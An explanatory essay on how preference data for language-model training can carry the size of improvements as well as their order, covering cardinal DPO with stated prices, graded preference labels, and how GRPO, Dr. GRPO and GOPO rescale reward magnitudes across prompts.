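To get a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers compare pairs of chatbot answers, choose the better one in each pair and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers said adding a price took only about 6% to 10% longer. For example, replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34, while getting a more formal description of the nuclear family was worth 0.13.

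The researchers then changed DPO so that training pushes the difference between the model's implied scores for two answers toward the stated price. They called this cardinal DPO (CDPO) and compared it with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

In the first test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Each method could choose any mixture of the two models, and its choice counted as correct if it gave more weight to the preferred one. CDPO was correct in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was correct in 44 and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as correct when a labeller had no preference.

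This is the most direct evidence that prices add useful information, but comparisons alone led to the right model five times out of six. The same labellers gave the prices and the overall verdicts, so some may have chosen a model by adding up the prices they had just stated. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which could exaggerate the gain.

The second experiment simulated preferences with a reward model instead of human labellers. CDPO used the exact difference between two answers' rewards, while DPO used only which answer won. On Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, training with CDPO produced new answers with a 50% higher average reward than training with DPO. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much magnitudes can help when they are perfectly accurate and the test uses the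 same scale, conditions that no human labeller could meet.

The third experiment repeated the training with the labellers' real prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as the labeller ordered them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs where the better answer wins on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
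| Pairs where the better answer wins on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum expected the near-tie in the first row. Prices don't help a model get more pairs right, but they can shift training towards the pairs that matter. The other rows fit this explanation, since CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on style.

However, both methods ordered the pairs correctly only slightly more often than chance. The results also changed greatly with β, which sets how strongly training penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. With β at 0.01, CDPO ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, while with β at 0.25 both ordered 34.0% correctly. The researchers give no significance tests for this experiment, so it offers much weaker support than the first.

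### Do prices provide a common unit?

Money can serve as a unit of value if each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying. That assumption is reasonable for small improvements, because spending a dollar or two barely changes what anyone can afford. It is less reasonable for medical advice that could kill someone. A person might give up most of their savings to avoid such advice, and the last thousand dollars would be much harder to give up than the first.

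The labellers didn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different. But that analysis found that people overstate larger amounts by a larger factor, which would give important prompts too much weight. Labellers might also make the opposite error and offer similar amounts for a minor medical correction and a vital one, just as the number of birds hardly affected people's offers in the Georgia survey.

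The researchers also divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which can erase real differences just as standardising raters' scores can. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem holds only if the constant is the same for every prompt. Only one labeller priced each pair in the training data, so dividing by each labeller's own standard deviation changes the relative weight of different prompts.

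Some labellers rated improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars, and the dataset mixes these ratings with the prices. In a separate check on shared examples, the labellers' judgements agreed only about 67% of the time. The prices probably contain information about importance, since a model trained on them predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. But they are a noisy way to set a unit, and they reflect what an improvement is worth to a paid labeller, who may value it very differently from the person who needs the medical advice.

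### When is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Their argument works well for best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and a reward model picks the one to show the user. Any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as squaring positive scores, leaves the winner the same. Choosing the best answer to one prompt also doesn't affect the answer to another, so there are no trade-offs between prompts.

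They therefore replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier, which predicts from each answer alone whether it won its comparison. They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using other reward models as simulated annotators. The classifiers generally chose better answers from sets of 500, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

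These experiments show that developers can choose among finished answers without Bradley–Terry, but they don't test whether order is enough to train the chatbot itself. Sun and colleagues require the correct order across prompts as well as within them, but even that order doesn't determine how much each prompt matters in training. If the medical answers are worth 0 and 100 and the history answers 0 and 0.2, changing the 0.2 to 99 preserves the order of all four but makes the history prompt almost as important as the medical one.

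Magnitudes can matter during training even with a single prompt, because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and β is 1. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher, its probability rises to 55%, and if its reward is 1 higher, to 73%. When the rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages are also the shares of raters who preferred the answer, so the chatbot learns to give each answer as often as raters would choose it. A developer who wants the better answer every time would need larger reward differences or a weaker penalty.

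### What "slightly better" can add

Instead of asking for prices, developers can let annotators say whether an answer is better or only slightly better. Liu and colleagues note that Meta's Llama team collected four degrees of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and threw away the comparisons in the others. To use such labels, Liu and colleagues turn each into a number, Z, between 0 and 1, and train the reward model to minimise

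−Z log P − (1 − Z) log(1 − P),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins. A single comparison would fit best when P equals Z. If "slightly better" has a Z of 0.75, the first answer's score should be log 3, or about 1.1, higher. A tie has a Z of 0.5 and pulls the two scores together.

They tested this with simulated labels from another reward model, and measured accuracy on a different set of comparisons from those used in training:

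| Type of label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On new examples from the training dataset, finer labels improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. With that instruction, grades carry the same kind of information as votes but with less noise, so a reward model can learn from fewer of them. But the grades still don't show how much an improvement matters. An annotator who follows the instruction should call both a corrected spelling error and a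 corrected medical error clearly better, because almost everyone would prefer the corrected answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises assigning numbers or margins to grades by intuition. It instead uses ordinal regression, the family of models that includes the ordered probit, and predicts the strength of preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. With this method, nobody has to choose the numbers by hand, but the grades must still mean the same thing across prompts if they are used to set the prompts' relative importance.

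*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by how strong the preference is, which is closer to ranking improvements by size. It infers strength from signs such as how quickly an annotator chose, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons only against others made under similar conditions, such as by the same annotator. It then trains the model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% as much data.

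A complete and accurate ranking of improvements could fix the unit across prompts, under conditions like those Krantz and his colleagues gave for judgements of differences. Response times may not provide such a ranking, because an annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need a minute to find a dangerous dose. The more important improvement would then look like the weaker preference. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between annotators, which has the same weakness as vote shares.

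### Rewards of 100 and 0.2 after standardising

Even if a reward model has the right unit, the training method may remove it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and scores them. It then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

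Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and it pushes harder when the advantage is larger. Suppose the chatbot writes two answers to the medical question, with rewards of 0 and 100. The mean and standard deviation are both 50, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If two answers to the history question have rewards of 0 and 0.2, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are also −1 and +1.

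GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each prompt's answers and divides by their standard deviation. By Whitfill and Slocum's second theorem, subtracting the mean is harmless, because each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. But dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own unit, so a developer could collect 25,000 prices, train an excellent reward model on them, and then lose most of the information about which prompts matter more. The relative spacing of answers to the same prompt survives. For example, rewards of 0, 10 and 100 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, and so do rewards of 0, 0.02 and 0.2.

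Developers have often used GRPO for mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then affects how much weight training gives to easy and hard problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this division and proposed removing it, along with a division by the length of each answer, which weakens the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer. The revised method, Dr. GRPO (short for "done right"), kept answers from growing wildly in tests on a small model. But the researchers removed both divisions at once, and answer length is weak evidence of whether problems now had the right weights.

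With eight answers to each problem, the two methods give these advantages:

| Method and result | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 of 8 correct | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRPO, 7 of 8 correct | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| Dr. GRPO, 4 of 8 correct | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO, 7 of 8 correct | +0.13 | −0.88 | 0.22 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says GRPO gives the strongest signal on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the one wrong answer in a group of eight, but the average size of the advantage is still larger when half the answers are correct. GRPO gives a problem with seven of eight answers correct 66% of the weight of an evenly split one, while Dr. GRPO gives it 44%. *DisCO* (2025) points out that Dr. GRPO still weights problems by p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct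 answers, so removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't treat all problems equally.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO's division makes it in effect maximise 2 arcsin √p for each problem, where p is the probability of success. Dr. GRPO maximises p itself. GRPO therefore weights a small increase in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 99%. Going from 99% to 99.1% counts about five times as much as going from 50% to 50.1%. That might suit a safety test where rare failures matter most, but the developer may never have intended to make that value judgement.

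The November 2026 guide presents Dr. GRPO as one of three named repairs to GRPO, so the change has become a standard option. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that Dr. GRPO is equivalent to RLOO, another source of the idea, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. With eight answers, RLOO's advantages are 8/7 as large as Dr. GRPO's for every prompt, so the two methods' advantages differ only by that constant factor. Both would keep the difference between 100 and 0.2 if the reward model had got it right.

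### Training on ranks alone

Some researchers would discard reward magnitudes on purpose. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models trained on comparisons are good at ordering answers but poor at judging how far apart they are. Their method gives the best answer in each group an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. Rewards of 0, 10 and 100 become −2, 0 and +2, and so do rewards of 0, 99 and 100.

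Experiments compared GOPO with GRPO by training three sizes of the Qwen3 model with each method on tasks such as summarising and chatting. GPT-5 compared answers from the two methods after the same number of training steps. With the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the stage of training and how randomly the models wrote. In several tests, GOPO reached GRPO's best score on new prompts in about half as many steps.

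Part of this gain may come from larger updates rather than from using ranks. With eight answers per prompt, the average squared advantage in GOPO is 1.7 times that in GRPO, and the researchers used the same learning rate for both. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.3 would have made the updates similar in size and the test fairer.

Ranks can also exaggerate trivial differences. If eight answers are almost equally good, GOPO still spreads their advantages from −2 to +2, so training responds strongly to an order that may be mostly noise. GRPO also magnifies small differences when it divides by a small standard deviation.

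Neither GOPO nor GRPO preserves differences in reward magnitude between prompts, so comparing them can't show whether those differences are useful. GOPO's results suggest only that the spacing of a reward model's scores within a prompt may be unreliable. A developer could accept that and still give a medical prompt more weight than a history prompt by multiplying all its advantages by a larger number. Choosing that number would require a judgement about how much more the medical answer matters, which can't be derived from rankings of the answers to each prompt.
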